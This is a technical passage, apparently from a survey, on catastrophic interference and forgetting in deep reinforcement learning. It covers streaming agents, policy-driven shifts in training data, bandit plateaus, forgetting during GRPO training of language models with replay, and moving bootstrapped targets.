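They also tested the effect of stale data, using a simulated four-legged robot whose floor alternated between rough and slippery every two million steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, had a buffer of a million transitions. Its return collapsed after the first change, when nearly everything in the buffer came from the old floor, and stayed low even after the buffer had refilled. Stale data may explain the initial fall but not the failure to recover. Smaller buffers helped in some periods but did not solve the problem.

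The necessary buffer size also depends on which part of the network needs protection. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks while replaying some of the old images. A small buffer preserved the network's internal features well enough for a newly trained linear output layer to tell the old classes apart. The network's own output layer needed far more replay to do the same, and the difference disappeared only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. The difference was larger in networks that shared one output layer across all tasks, which is closer to DQN's design. These were supervised tasks with abrupt switches, so the buffer sizes cannot be carried over to a game. But the result suggests that a DQN agent with a small buffer could lose accurate values while keeping useful features.

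### Learning from a stream without a buffer

*Streaming* deep reinforcement learning uses no buffer. The agent updates once on each transition and then discards it, so it learns from the correlated data in their original order. Elsayed and colleagues quote a 2015 warning by Mnih and colleagues that an agent trained this way "could get stuck in a poor local minimum, or even diverge catastrophically". In the original DQN paper, Mnih and colleagues gave correlation as a reason for inefficient learning, but attributed the risk of divergence to a feedback loop in which the network's estimates determine its next training data.

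Elsayed and colleagues found that standard methods usually fail in this setting. They tried 30 configurations of each method and chose the best one for each task. On Atari, where the search included step sizes as small as 10⁻⁷, streaming DQN had a median score below 0.001 and plain Q-learning with a neural network scored about 0.15. On 50 simulated control tasks, they also tested a streaming *actor-critic* method, which trains a policy network alongside a value network. Even with its best settings, some runs diverged on 35 of the tasks. Divergence is a different failure from interference, so forgetting cannot explain all of these results.

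They then developed Stream-X, a recipe for making streaming agents work. It rescales observations and rewards using running statistics, normalises the signals inside the network, and initialises 95% of the weights to zero, which confines each early update to fewer connections. The current version also has an optimiser that limits the effect of any single frame. For each weight, it tracks the recent size of the raw changes u_t in a value m_t, which rises at once to match any larger change and otherwise shrinks by 0.005% per step. The weight then moves by α times u_t/m_t, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since m_t is never smaller than |u_t|, no weight can move by more than α in one step. RMSProp, a common optimiser, divides by a running average instead, so with a decay rate of 0.999 a sudden large gradient can move a weight by almost 32α.

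The last ingredient is an *eligibility trace*, a fading sum of recent gradients:

$$z_t = \gamma\lambda\, z_{t-1} + \nabla_w Q_w(s_t,a_t)$$

The raw change is δ_t z_t, so each TD error also corrects the estimates for states the agent visited shortly before. In these experiments γ was 0.99 and λ was 0.8, so the weight of a past gradient halved about every three steps.

One of the resulting agents, Stream-SARSA, reached a median score of 0.975 on the 58 Atari games with a single configuration, compared with 0.66 for DQN with a million stored transitions. DQN is an old baseline, so this does not show that streaming beats the best agents that use replay. The recipe did less well on the control tasks, where an agent called Stream-RAC scored 0.52. Taking the better of SAC and PPO on each task, with their usual buffers, gave a median of 1.0.

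Nothing in the recipe brings old states back into training. A trace that halves every three steps cannot refresh what the network learned about a level the agent left 10,000 frames ago. Stream-X learned anyway, which suggests that the lack of such practice is not enough to make streaming agents fail. Oversized updates seem to explain much of the failure. When Elsayed and colleagues removed the optimiser, performance on the four-legged robot became severely unstable and collapsed. The importance of each ingredient varied by task. Good performance on the Atari game Frostbite depended on normalisation and traces, while Enduro required little besides the optimiser. The recipe may also reduce interference, since sparse weights and bounded updates both limit side effects on other states, but the paper's diagnostics, such as the share of inactive units, do not measure interference.

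In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) directly control how much each update changes the value estimate. In the simplest version, each update moves V(s), the estimated value of the current state, by a fixed fraction η of the TD error, which requires a step size of η/‖∇V(s)‖². They describe this control as "effectively replacing the implicit averaging of replay".

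The rule does not remove interference. The two-state estimator already follows it with η = 1, because its gradient at B has a squared length of 2 and its step size is 0.5, but the first update still halves the estimate for A. For a linear estimator, an update at B changes the estimate for A by k(A, B)/k(B, B) times the change at B, whatever the step size. Sharifnassab and colleagues acknowledge that a large step at a state with a small gradient can cause large unintended changes elsewhere. A safeguard against this did not help on their benchmarks, so these changes may not have limited performance there.

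In an experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained a streaming agent for five million steps on each of several simulated robots, froze its policy, and trained a new value network on the stream of correlated data that the policy produced. Their method had a lower error throughout than the earlier Stream-X method, so the size of updates matters even when the policy never changes. Because both methods learned from the stream in order, the comparison does not show how much either would have gained from shuffled data.

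In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) argue that correlated frames can make a network overfit its recent trajectory, and they tried to reduce the correlation between updates. They gave their agents the additional task of predicting the network's internal representation of the next five frames. They removed the part of each gradient for this task that pointed along the running average of earlier ones.

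On 26 Atari games, the prediction task raised one agent's score from 0.03 to 0.61 after 40 million frames. The score is the mean of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Also removing the repeated part of the gradient raised it only to 0.62. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the same removal raised the score from 37.6 to 43.1, with an uncertainty of about 7 points on each figure. Learning more from each frame apparently helped the Atari agent far more than decorrelating its updates did. But the test was incomplete, because the ordinary value updates remained as correlated as before.

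Nilaksh and colleagues also gave a streaming DQN agent a buffer of five transitions, which raised its score from 0.12 to 0.13. Such a small gain is unsurprising if neighbouring frames are nearly identical. In the two-state process, two random draws from five consecutive frames have an average correlation of 0.92.

More recent streaming agents compete with buffered ones on some benchmarks. In *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy and White (2026) give each weight its own step size and include that step size in the eligibility trace. They report that their agents beat an earlier Stream-X agent on all five MinAtar games. Compared with DQN, which uses a replay buffer, the agents scored higher in Seaquest, about the same in Freeway and Space Invaders, and lower in Asterix and Breakout. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability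 with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) reports results competitive with PPO on tasks where the agent must remember earlier observations.

Streaming updates can also start after ordinary training. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated walking robot with PPO, then switched to streaming updates, leaving the environment unchanged for the first 500,000 steps. They conclude that a pretrained policy can maintain its performance after such a switch. In object-handling tasks, however, performance declined over time.

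Most of these agents learned from correlated data while their policies and targets were also changing, so correlation alone does not prevent learning. High returns do not prove that a streaming agent remembers old states, because it may forget them and relearn them quickly, as the two-state estimator does at the start of each visit. On the alternating floor, a Stream-X agent recovered after repeated changes, but Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether it had retained its earlier skill or learned it again. An agent can relearn quickly as long as it keeps returning to the states it has forgotten. A frozen policy keeps bringing the two-state agent back to A, but a policy that depends on the damaged estimates may not.

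## A changing policy changes its own training data

While a policy is still learning, each change in behaviour changes which states the agent visits, and so what it trains on next.

### How far a policy moves its data

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe where a policy takes an agent by its *discounted state distribution*:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

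This is the share of time the agent spends in state s under policy π, with later steps counting for less. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. For the corridor, we set γ = 0.9 and count a finished game as a state the agent never leaves. An agent that always walks right has a share of 0.1 for square 4, 0.09 for square 5 and 0.081 for square 6, and never visits squares 2 and 3. An agent that always walks left has the same shares for squares 4, 3 and 2, and never visits squares 5 and 6.

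In longer tasks, even a moderate change in behaviour can greatly change the training data. Suppose that a maze has ten junctions in a row and that a wrong turn at any of them ends the game. An agent that turns correctly half the time reaches the end in 0.5¹⁰ of its games, or about one in a thousand. If it learns to turn correctly 90% of the time, it reaches the end in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same number of games then produces about 350 times as many visits to the end of the maze. The first junction's share of all the agent's decisions falls from 50% to 15%, because the games last longer.

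The state distribution matters for learning because the gradient at a state is proportional to how often the agent visits it. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the formula for the simplest kind of policy, which stores the probability of each action in each state as a separate number. If V is the expected return from the start of the game, then

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d^{\pi}(s)\; Q(s,a)$$

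In a state the agent never visits, d is zero and so is the gradient. The agent that always walks left therefore learns nothing about squares 5 and 6, and on square 4 the gradient favours the step it already takes. The paper proves that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal policy, but only if the agent's state distribution covers the states an optimal policy would visit.

Limiting the change in the policy does not necessarily limit the change in the data. Achiam and colleagues proved the following bound for an old policy π and a new policy π′:

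$$\sum_s \left| d^{\pi'}(s) - d^{\pi}(s) \right| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[ D(s) \right]$$

Here D(s) is the amount of probability that moves between actions in state s. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 198. If an update moves 1% of the probability in every state, the bound is 1.98. Two distributions with no state in common differ by 2, so the bound allows almost any change in the state distribution.

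This is a worst case, but large shifts can happen in very simple environments. Suppose an agent always stays in one room until an update gives it a 1% chance at each step of leaving through a door that does not reopen. With γ = 0.99, the share of the agent's discounted time spent in the room falls from 100% to 50%. Even a small policy change that PPO's clipping rule permits can have an effect like this.

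In *Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) plotted the states a simulated agent visited during training and found that their distribution shifted within a single task. Their example is a robot that has to learn to stand before it can learn to walk. The plot doesn't show forgetting, but they argue that the robot forgets how to stand while it learns to walk, then has to relearn it, in a cycle that wastes data.

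### A bandit that learns one context at a time

Schaul and colleagues worked out exactly what happens when interference and self-generated data combine. Their toy problem, mentioned earlier, is a *contextual bandit*, a game that lasts one step. The agent sees context 1 or context 2, equally often, and picks action 1 or action 2. It earns a reward of 1 for action 1 in context 1 and for action 2 in context 2, and 0 otherwise. The problem has no bootstrapped targets or sequences of states, so the only part of the data that can shift is which actions the agent tries.

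The policy has three weights. Write J₁ for the probability of the correct action in context 1, which is also the expected reward there, and J₂ for the same quantity in context 2. Then

$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The weights θ₁ and θ₂ each apply to one context. The third weight, θ₃, is a bias towards action 1 that both contexts share. Raising it helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2.

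The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the gradients are

$$\nabla J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,(1,0,1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = J_2(1-J_2)\,(0,1,-1)$$

The two vectors have an inner product of −1 and each has length √2, which gives the cosine of −½.

The agent learns by REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Whenever an action earns a reward, the update makes that action more likely by following the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. In context 1, this gradient is (1 − J₁)(1, 0, 1) for the correct action. The agent earns the reward only when it picks that action, which happens with probability J₁, so the average update is J₁(1 − J₁)(1, 0, 1), which equals ∇J₁. This update is small when J₁ is near 1, because the agent has little left to learn, and when J₁ is near 0, because the agent's own behaviour rarely produces a reward to learn from.

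If the steps are very small, the weights follow the sum of the two gradients. The rate at which J₁ changes is the inner product of ∇J₁ with this sum, and likewise for J₂. Writing a for J₁(1 − J₁) and b for J₂(1 − J₂),

$$\dot J_1 = 2a^2 - ab, \qquad \dot J_2 = 2b^2 - ab$$

In each equation, the first term comes from the context's own updates and the second is the harm done by the other context's updates.

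Suppose the agent picks the correct action half the time in context 1 and a tenth of the time in context 2. Then a = 0.25 and b = 0.09, so J₁ rises at a rate of 0.125 − 0.0225, or about 0.10, while J₂ changes at a rate of 0.0162 − 0.0225, or about −0.006. The agent is getting worse in context 2 even though half its games take place there. If training continues, J₂ drops to about 0.08 before it starts to recover, by which time J₁ has passed 0.8.

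Schaul and colleagues call such a region *winner-take-all* because learning improves one context while the other stalls or gets worse. Context 1 wins whenever a is at least 2b, which means J₁ is at least twice J₂ when both probabilities are close to zero. If an agent starts near zero and all angles representing the ratio of J₁ to J₂ are equally likely, it has about a 59% chance of starting in a region where one context wins.

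The equations have four points at which learning stops. At (0, 0) the agent is always wrong, and any small success moves it away. At (1, 1) it is always right, and nearby policies converge to this point. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are *saddle points*, which attract the policy from some directions and repel it in others. Near (1, 0), both contexts have almost no gradient, because the agent has mastered context 1 and hardly ever tries the correct action in context 2. Once J₁ has reached 1, J₂ takes about 7 units of time to climb to 0.5 from 0.1, 54 from 0.01, and about 506 from 0.001. So if J₂ falls a little further while the agent learns context 1, the plateau that follows is much longer.

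In simulations that started with J₁ + J₂ = 0.2, about half the runs reached a plateau flat enough to make learning ten times slower than necessary. In a fifth of them, the slowest rate of progress was 10⁻⁵ or less.

### Why the plateau needs both ingredients

The same equations show what happens without the shared weight or without the self-generated data. The table gives the rates of change at J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1 for four ways of training.

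| Training | Change in J₁ | Change in J₂ |
|---|---|---|
| On the agent's own actions, with the shared bias | +0.103 | −0.006 |
| On the agent's own actions, without the shared bias | +0.063 | +0.008 |
| On 90% its own and 10% random actions, with the shared bias | +0.094 | +0.0002 |
| On the correct actions (supervised), with the shared bias | +0.025 | +0.117 |

Without the shared bias, J₂ rises slowly but never falls. The saddle points remain, but learning one context no longer drives the policy towards them.

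In supervised learning, every example is labeled with the correct action, so the factors J₁ and J₂ drop out of the updates. The gradients still have a cosine of −½, but the context with more left to learn produces the larger update. Interference can still lower performance. At J₁ = 0.9 and J₂ = 0.1, J₁ falls at a rate of 0.063 while J₂ rises at 0.153. The drop occurs in the context that the agent has nearly mastered, and training on the data will soon correct it. Schaul and colleagues proved that supervised learning has neither saddle points nor plateaus in this problem.

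Random actions help for a similar reason. Even if J₂ is zero, an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time occasionally finds the correct action in context 2, and the update can then make that action more likely. In the simulations, flat plateaus disappeared when the agent trained on uniformly random actions, when it used supervised learning, and when each context had its own network.

Osband (2026) concluded in *Delightful Policy Gradient* that, compared with supervised learning, the average policy gradient gives too much weight to contexts the policy already handles well, and that collecting more samples does not correct this. In the bandit at J₁ = 0.5 and J₂ = 0.1, the policy gradient gives context 1 about 2.8 times the weight of context 2, while supervised learning gives context 2 more weight, by a factor of 1.8.

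Self-generated data can also cause a plateau without any interference between contexts. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) considers a bandit with three actions and no separate contexts. When the policy started with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94% for the three actions, training took more than 7,000 updates to escape from a poor policy. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, attribute such delays to self-trapping, in which updates from bad actions reinforce the policy's most probable action and can initially make the best action less likely. In the two-context bandit, interference makes a plateau much more likely by pulling the policy towards the saddle points.

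The bandit explains slow learning better than it explains sudden forgetting. If the agent has nearly mastered context 2 (J₂ = 0.95) and is halfway through learning context 1, J₂ falls at a rate of 0.007 to about 0.93, then recovers. The drop is small because context 2 still appears in half the games and the agent keeps earning rewards there.

In a video game with several rooms, the policy would also affect how often each room appears. Schaul and colleagues expect this to strengthen the effect, since an agent tends to spend its time where it already earns rewards. Adding contexts makes the problem worse even in the bandit. With eight contexts and eight actions, most runs learned the last few contexts one at a time, and each plateau took exponentially longer to escape than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest that this may explain some plateaus on Atari, but acknowledge that many deep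 reinforcement learning agents show no plateaus. Fedus and colleagues later tested for interference in Atari games.

### Fixed questions and shifting answers

Training a language model with GRPO resembles the bandit on a much larger scale. Each question is a context, each answer is an action, and the program rewards correct answers. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that the useful training data shift even when the program draws questions at random from a fixed set. In GRPO, a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong gives no gradient, because no answer's reward differs from the group's average. With groups of eight, a question that the model answers correctly half the time gives a gradient on 99% of its appearances. The figure falls to 57% at a success rate of 90% or 10%, and to 8% at a success rate of 99% or 1%. As the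 model improves, different questions supply the gradient, and its answers to each question also change.

The term *endogenous forgetting* has been used for a decline in abilities the model already had, caused by shifts in the data that the learning algorithm itself produces.

Two earlier papers found signs of such a decline. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, applied the winner-take-all account to language models trained on about 40,000 mathematics questions. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On the Minerva benchmark, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 11.6% to 29.4% but lowered its pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%. The trained model was more reliable on average, but it no longer solved some questions that it had previously solved in a few of its attempts.

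They also found that training made the original model's correct solutions less and less likely, and attributed this to negative interference between questions. The decline could also have another cause. The probabilities of all possible responses to a question add up to 1, so if a model comes to favor one correct solution, its other correct solutions become less likely even without interference from other questions. The fall in pass@256 is better evidence of interference, because it shows that the model failed to find any correct solution in 256 attempts on more of the questions.

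Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, followed questions that a model with 8 billion parameters had mastered, meaning that all eight answers in a group were correct. When they retested these questions later in training, 269 of 1,275 groups (21%) contained at least one wrong answer. This figure alone is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model with a constant 97% success rate on a question would make at least one mistake in about 22% of groups.

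In a more informative comparison, they started from the same saved model and returned mastered questions to training either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. When the delayed questions returned, the model that had reviewed them early was more likely to answer them correctly on every attempt, and its advantage grew with the delay. The model therefore forgot more the longer it trained only on other questions. A method that devoted about 2% of training to such reviews raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 60.25 to 64.06.

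### The same answers in a different order

None of these results separates the effect of data order from everything else that happens in reinforcement learning, but a supervised experiment by Shen and colleagues does. They first trained a model with GRPO and saved every answer whose reward was above its group's average, in the order the model produced them. They then trained two fresh copies of the original model to imitate the saved answers in a single pass, one in the original order and the other in random order. The answers and training settings were the same, so any difference between the copies must come from the order.

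They repeated this in six settings, covering logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming, with models of up to about 3 billion parameters. The logic puzzles are "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie.

Average accuracy can hide forgetting if the model improves on some questions while getting worse on others. Splitting the change in pass@1 into two parts makes this forgetting visible. Let m(q, t) be the model's success rate on question q at time t, and m\*(q, t) its best success rate on that question up to time t. The *attained gain* is the average over questions of m\*(q, t) − m(q, 0), and the *unrecovered loss* is the average of m\*(q, t) − m(q, t). The net change is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. For example, if the success rate on a question rises from 20% to 80% and then falls to 50%, the attained gain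 is 60 points, the unrecovered loss is 30 points and the net improvement is 30 points.

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so these measures can show forgetting that did not occur. To avoid this, Shen and colleagues split the sampled answers in two, used one half to find the best checkpoint and the other to estimate its success rate, and then swapped the halves.

The table shows results at the end of training, with the original order first and the shuffled order second. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

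| Task and model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 | 54.0 / 48.6 | 9.5 / 7.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 | 15.6 / 14.0 | 7.9 / 3.6 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 | 16.5 / 14.3 | 7.3 / 4.4 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 | 28.4 / 25.4 | 4.7 / 2.9 |
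| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 | 41.8 / 37.5 | 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 | 36.8 / 33.4 | 7.3 / 2.8 |

The original order produced both more unrecovered loss and more attained gain than shuffled data in all six settings, so the shifting data apparently help the model learn as well as making it forget. In four settings, the extra loss outweighed the extra gain, and pass@1 was lower. In the other two, logic puzzles and programming with Qwen2.5-3B, the original order gave a higher pass@1. For the logic puzzles, pass@64 was also slightly higher.

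Part of the pattern may come from the measures. A success rate that swings up and down has a higher peak than a steady one, which raises both the attained gain and the unrecovered loss. Shen and colleagues found larger swings on individual questions with the original order. However, pass@64 does not depend on past peaks, and shuffling raised it in five of the six settings, by as much as 7.5 points.

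They also compared how well the two copies of Llama3.2-3B fitted their training answers on programming. The copy trained in the original order and the copy trained in shuffled order fitted the newest answers about equally well. On older answers, the first copy's error stopped falling and began to creep up. The shuffled-order copy's error stayed lower, even though partway through training it had seen only some of those answers and the first copy had seen them all.

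The loss of gradient from mastered questions cannot fully explain why the model forgets them. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the answers from all-correct groups left in. The original order again caused more unrecovered loss in every setting, and this time it had the lower pass@64 in all six.

The experiment approximates reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The two copies learned only from successful answers, while GRPO also makes unsuccessful answers less likely. They also learned from recorded answers, which stayed the same even if a copy forgot how to solve a question. In a live run, the model would then produce fewer correct answers to that question to learn from. The experiment shows that a shift in the data can cause forgetting by itself, but it leaves out the effect of forgetting on later data.

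### Replaying past successes

Shuffling is impossible in a live run because it would require answers the model has not yet produced. Shen and colleagues therefore stored the model's correct answers and mixed them back into training. In the supervised experiment with the original order, this reduced the unrecovered loss by between 0.8 and 6.9 points and raised pass@64 in all six settings, but it improved pass@1 in only three.

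They then added replay to GRPO itself. At each step, the program updated the model on its new answers and also trained it to reproduce some stored correct answers, with a tenth of the weight. It favoured questions on which the model's latest success rate was low. After replaying a question, it set that question's chance of selection to zero and let it recover gradually, so that the same few questions did not dominate. The table compares the original model, ordinary GRPO and GRPO with replay. It also includes a larger model and an additional task, sums in which letters stand for digits.

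| Task and model | Pass@1, GRPO / replay | Pass@64, original / GRPO / replay | Unrecovered loss, GRPO / replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 98.0 / 100.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Letter sums, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 / 58.6 | 22.4 / 31.8 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.1 / 25.5 | 63.6 / 54.0 / 62.7 | 9.6 / 3.4 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 19.7 / 19.9 | 60.2 / 42.7 / 57.8 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
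| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 / 41.3 | 77.3 / 68.8 / 75.5 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 / 65.2 | 84.8 / 70.3 / 83.7 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 / 67.0 | 85.8 / 80.0 / 83.5 | 6.3 / 3.2 |
| Programming, Llama3.2-3B | 60.5 / 59.6 | 80.8 / 69.8 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of the eight settings and raised pass@64 in all eight. It also raised pass@1 in seven, though by less than half a point in two of them. In mathematics and programming, ordinary GRPO lowered every model's pass@64, and replay recovered most of that drop but never all of it.

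Replay also gives the model extra supervised training on correct answers at every step, so better retention may not explain the whole improvement. In mathematics, the results suggest that retention matters most. With Qwen3-8B, replay lowered the attained gain from 28.2 to 22.1 points but cut the unrecovered loss by 13 points, so the final result was 6.9 points higher than without replay. Shen and colleagues did not have the computing budget to test models with more than 8 billion parameters. They expect the mechanism to persist in larger models, though greater capacity may reduce the interference.

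Shen and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy worked less well than replay. In mathematics, it limited what the model gained and still allowed more forgetting than replay did. The penalty protects only the abilities the model had at the start, not those it has learned since. Replay also made larger updates possible. In mathematics, training with replay remained stable at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, where ordinary GRPO collapsed and the penalty did not reliably prevent collapse.

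Forgetting also occurred on the training questions. In mathematics, the unrecovered loss on these questions grew throughout ordinary GRPO training, but in programming it remained small. This may be because the programming questions were repeated more often. The programming set had only 320 questions and each step used 64, so a question came back about every five steps. The mathematics set had about 53,000 questions, so the average gap was more than 800 steps. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast fits the delayed-review results of Qin and colleagues.

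The letter sums show how forgetting can cut off the data needed to reverse it. The original model solved 22.4% of the test puzzles at least once in 64 attempts, but its average success rate was only 0.4%, so it solved most of those puzzles only rarely. Ordinary GRPO largely stopped improving within 150 steps. By the end, pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8%, so the model solved each puzzle either every time or not at all. Losing a rare success hardly affects the average success rate, which helps explain why the measured unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points. But once the model stopped finding any correct answer to a puzzle, every answer in that puzzle's groups was wrong, and the groups gave no gradient. The share of training puzzles that gave a gradient fell to zero. With replay, the stored answers kept the model able to solve some of those puzzles, and it eventually solved 58.6% of the test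 set.

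## Bootstrapped targets move as the network learns

The recorded answers in the experiment by Shen and colleagues never changed during training. A DQN agent instead learns from targets computed partly from the network's own estimates for the next state. When those estimates change, the targets change too, even if the agent's policy and the contents of its buffer stay the same.

### How an error spreads backwards

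Suppose the estimate for the best action in some state is too high by e. The target one step earlier is then too high by γe. Once the network has learned that target, its estimate there is too high by γe as well, which makes the target one step further back too high by γ²e. An error of e therefore shifts the target k steps back by

$$\gamma^k e$$

With the corridor's discount of 0.9, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.35 ten steps back. Atari agents usually use a discount of 0.99, which shrinks the same error only to 0.90 ten steps back and 0.37 a hundred steps back.

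Overestimates spread more easily than underestimates because the target uses the highest estimate in the next state. On square 6 of the corridor, stepping right is worth 3 and stepping left is worth 2.43. If the estimate for stepping right rises by 2, the target for square 5 rises by 1.8. If it falls by 2, stepping left has the highest estimate, so the target falls by only 0.51.

### Better estimates and damaged estimates

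A target can move because the network's estimate for the next state has improved, or because an update on some unrelated state has damaged it. Write A′ for the state that follows A. An update on B with error δ_B changes the estimate for A by about αδ_B k(A, B) and the target for A by about γαδ_B k(A′, B), so the TD error at A changes by

$$\Delta\delta_A \;\approx\; \alpha\,\delta_B\left[\gamma\,k(A',B) - k(A,B)\right]$$

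This follows a derivation by Bengio and colleagues. In supervised learning, the first term in the bracket is missing because the label does not depend on the weights.

In the corridor, the target for square 5 rose from 1.8 to its correct value of 2.7 because the estimate for square 6 improved. The agent learns about distant rewards only through such changes in its targets.

Now suppose the network has learned the correct values for both squares, and updates on the left side of the corridor then lower its estimate for square 6 to 2.5. The target for square 5 falls to 2.25. When the transition from square 5 next appears in a batch, the update lowers a correct estimate of 2.7 towards 2.25, and the target for square 4 then falls as well.

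Retraining on an old example with a fixed label repairs damage, but here retraining on square 5 spreads the damage from square 6. The repair has to start from the winning step, where the target is only the reward. A buffer that has lost the transitions leading to the reward can therefore fail to protect the values of squares 4 and 5, even if it holds many transitions from those squares.

The TD error alone is not enough to tell whether a target moved because the network's value estimates improved or because interference made them worse. Measuring interference requires separating these two causes, which Fedus and colleagues did on Atari by holding the targets fixed.

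### Freezing the targets for a while

A target network keeps the targets fixed between refreshes. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the result as a sequence of regression tasks, with each refresh starting a new one. The tasks are only roughly stationary because the agent keeps adding transitions to the buffer. Some methods move the target weights slightly towards the current weights at every step instead of copying the current weights at intervals. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) traces this *soft update* to DDPG, an actor-critic method.

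Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, worked out what the refresh interval trades off when the agent stores its values in a table. Let Eₙ be the largest error in the table at the nth refresh, and let ηₙ be the expected error that remains when the program has finished fitting the nth set of targets. Then, on average,

$$E_{n+1} \;\le\; \gamma E_n + \eta_n$$

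The first term represents the progress from bootstrapping. If the network fitted every set of targets perfectly, each refresh would multiply the bound on the error by γ. With γ = 0.99, halving the bound would take 69 refreshes, so long gaps between refreshes slow learning. The second term is the error from refreshing too early. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of updates between refreshes. If η stays constant, the bound levels off at η/(1 − γ), which is 100η when γ = 0.99.

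In experiments on both a small gridworld and Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, learning sometimes failed entirely with the shortest intervals between refreshes. With medium intervals it progressed quickly and then plateaued, and with long ones it was slow but eventually succeeded. Weissmann and colleagues proved that the interval should grow by a constant factor from one refresh to the next, because rough targets are good enough early in training but later ones must be precise. The proven saving is only a logarithmic factor, but lengthening the interval made training considerably more stable in both experiments.

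The theory leaves out interference because it assumes a table, where updating one entry never changes another. In a network, a longer interval between refreshes also gives the program time to correct errors caused by interference before they reach the targets. If one update lowers the estimate for square 6 and a later one restores it before the refresh, the target for square 5 does not change. Any errors that remain at the refresh enter all the affected targets at once. In tests by Liu and colleagues, target networks reduced interference and losses of performance.

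### Learning without a target network

A target network takes extra memory and delays the spread of new information, as Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*. Several recent methods therefore omit the target network or keep only a small part of it.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduced the parallelised Q-network (PQN), which has neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. PQN plays many copies of the game at once, trains on the resulting data and then discards the data. Its targets come from the current network, so they move with every update, but two features limit how far they move.

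*Layer normalisation* rescales the outputs of a layer of hidden units separately for each input. In the network that Gallici and colleagues analyse, the rescaled outputs form a vector whose length is at most 1. The value estimate is a weighted sum of these outputs, so it cannot exceed the length of the last layer's weight vector, even for a state the network has never trained on. Gallici and colleagues proved that TD learning converges if the network is wide enough and a mild penalty also keeps the weights small, though the estimates it converges to may still be wrong.

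PQN also relies less on the estimate for the next state. It trains towards a *λ-return*, which mixes actual rewards with estimates from later in the game:

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma\left[\lambda R^\lambda_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\right]$$

At λ = 0, the λ-return is DQN's one-step target, and at λ = 1 it contains only rewards if the game is played to the end. On a set of ten Atari games, λ = 0.65 worked best and clearly beat λ = 0. With λ = 0.65 and γ = 0.99, an error of 1 in the estimate for the next state alone shifts the target by 0.35 instead of 0.99. The λ-return protects much less against errors that many states share. If the estimates for all later states are wrong by 1 in the same direction, a long λ-return still shifts by 0.97.

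PQN reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 Atari games. In a separate comparison, adding a buffer of a million transitions left its final performance unchanged but made training take about six times as long. An agent can therefore learn well while its targets move constantly, though these results do not measure how much interference remained.

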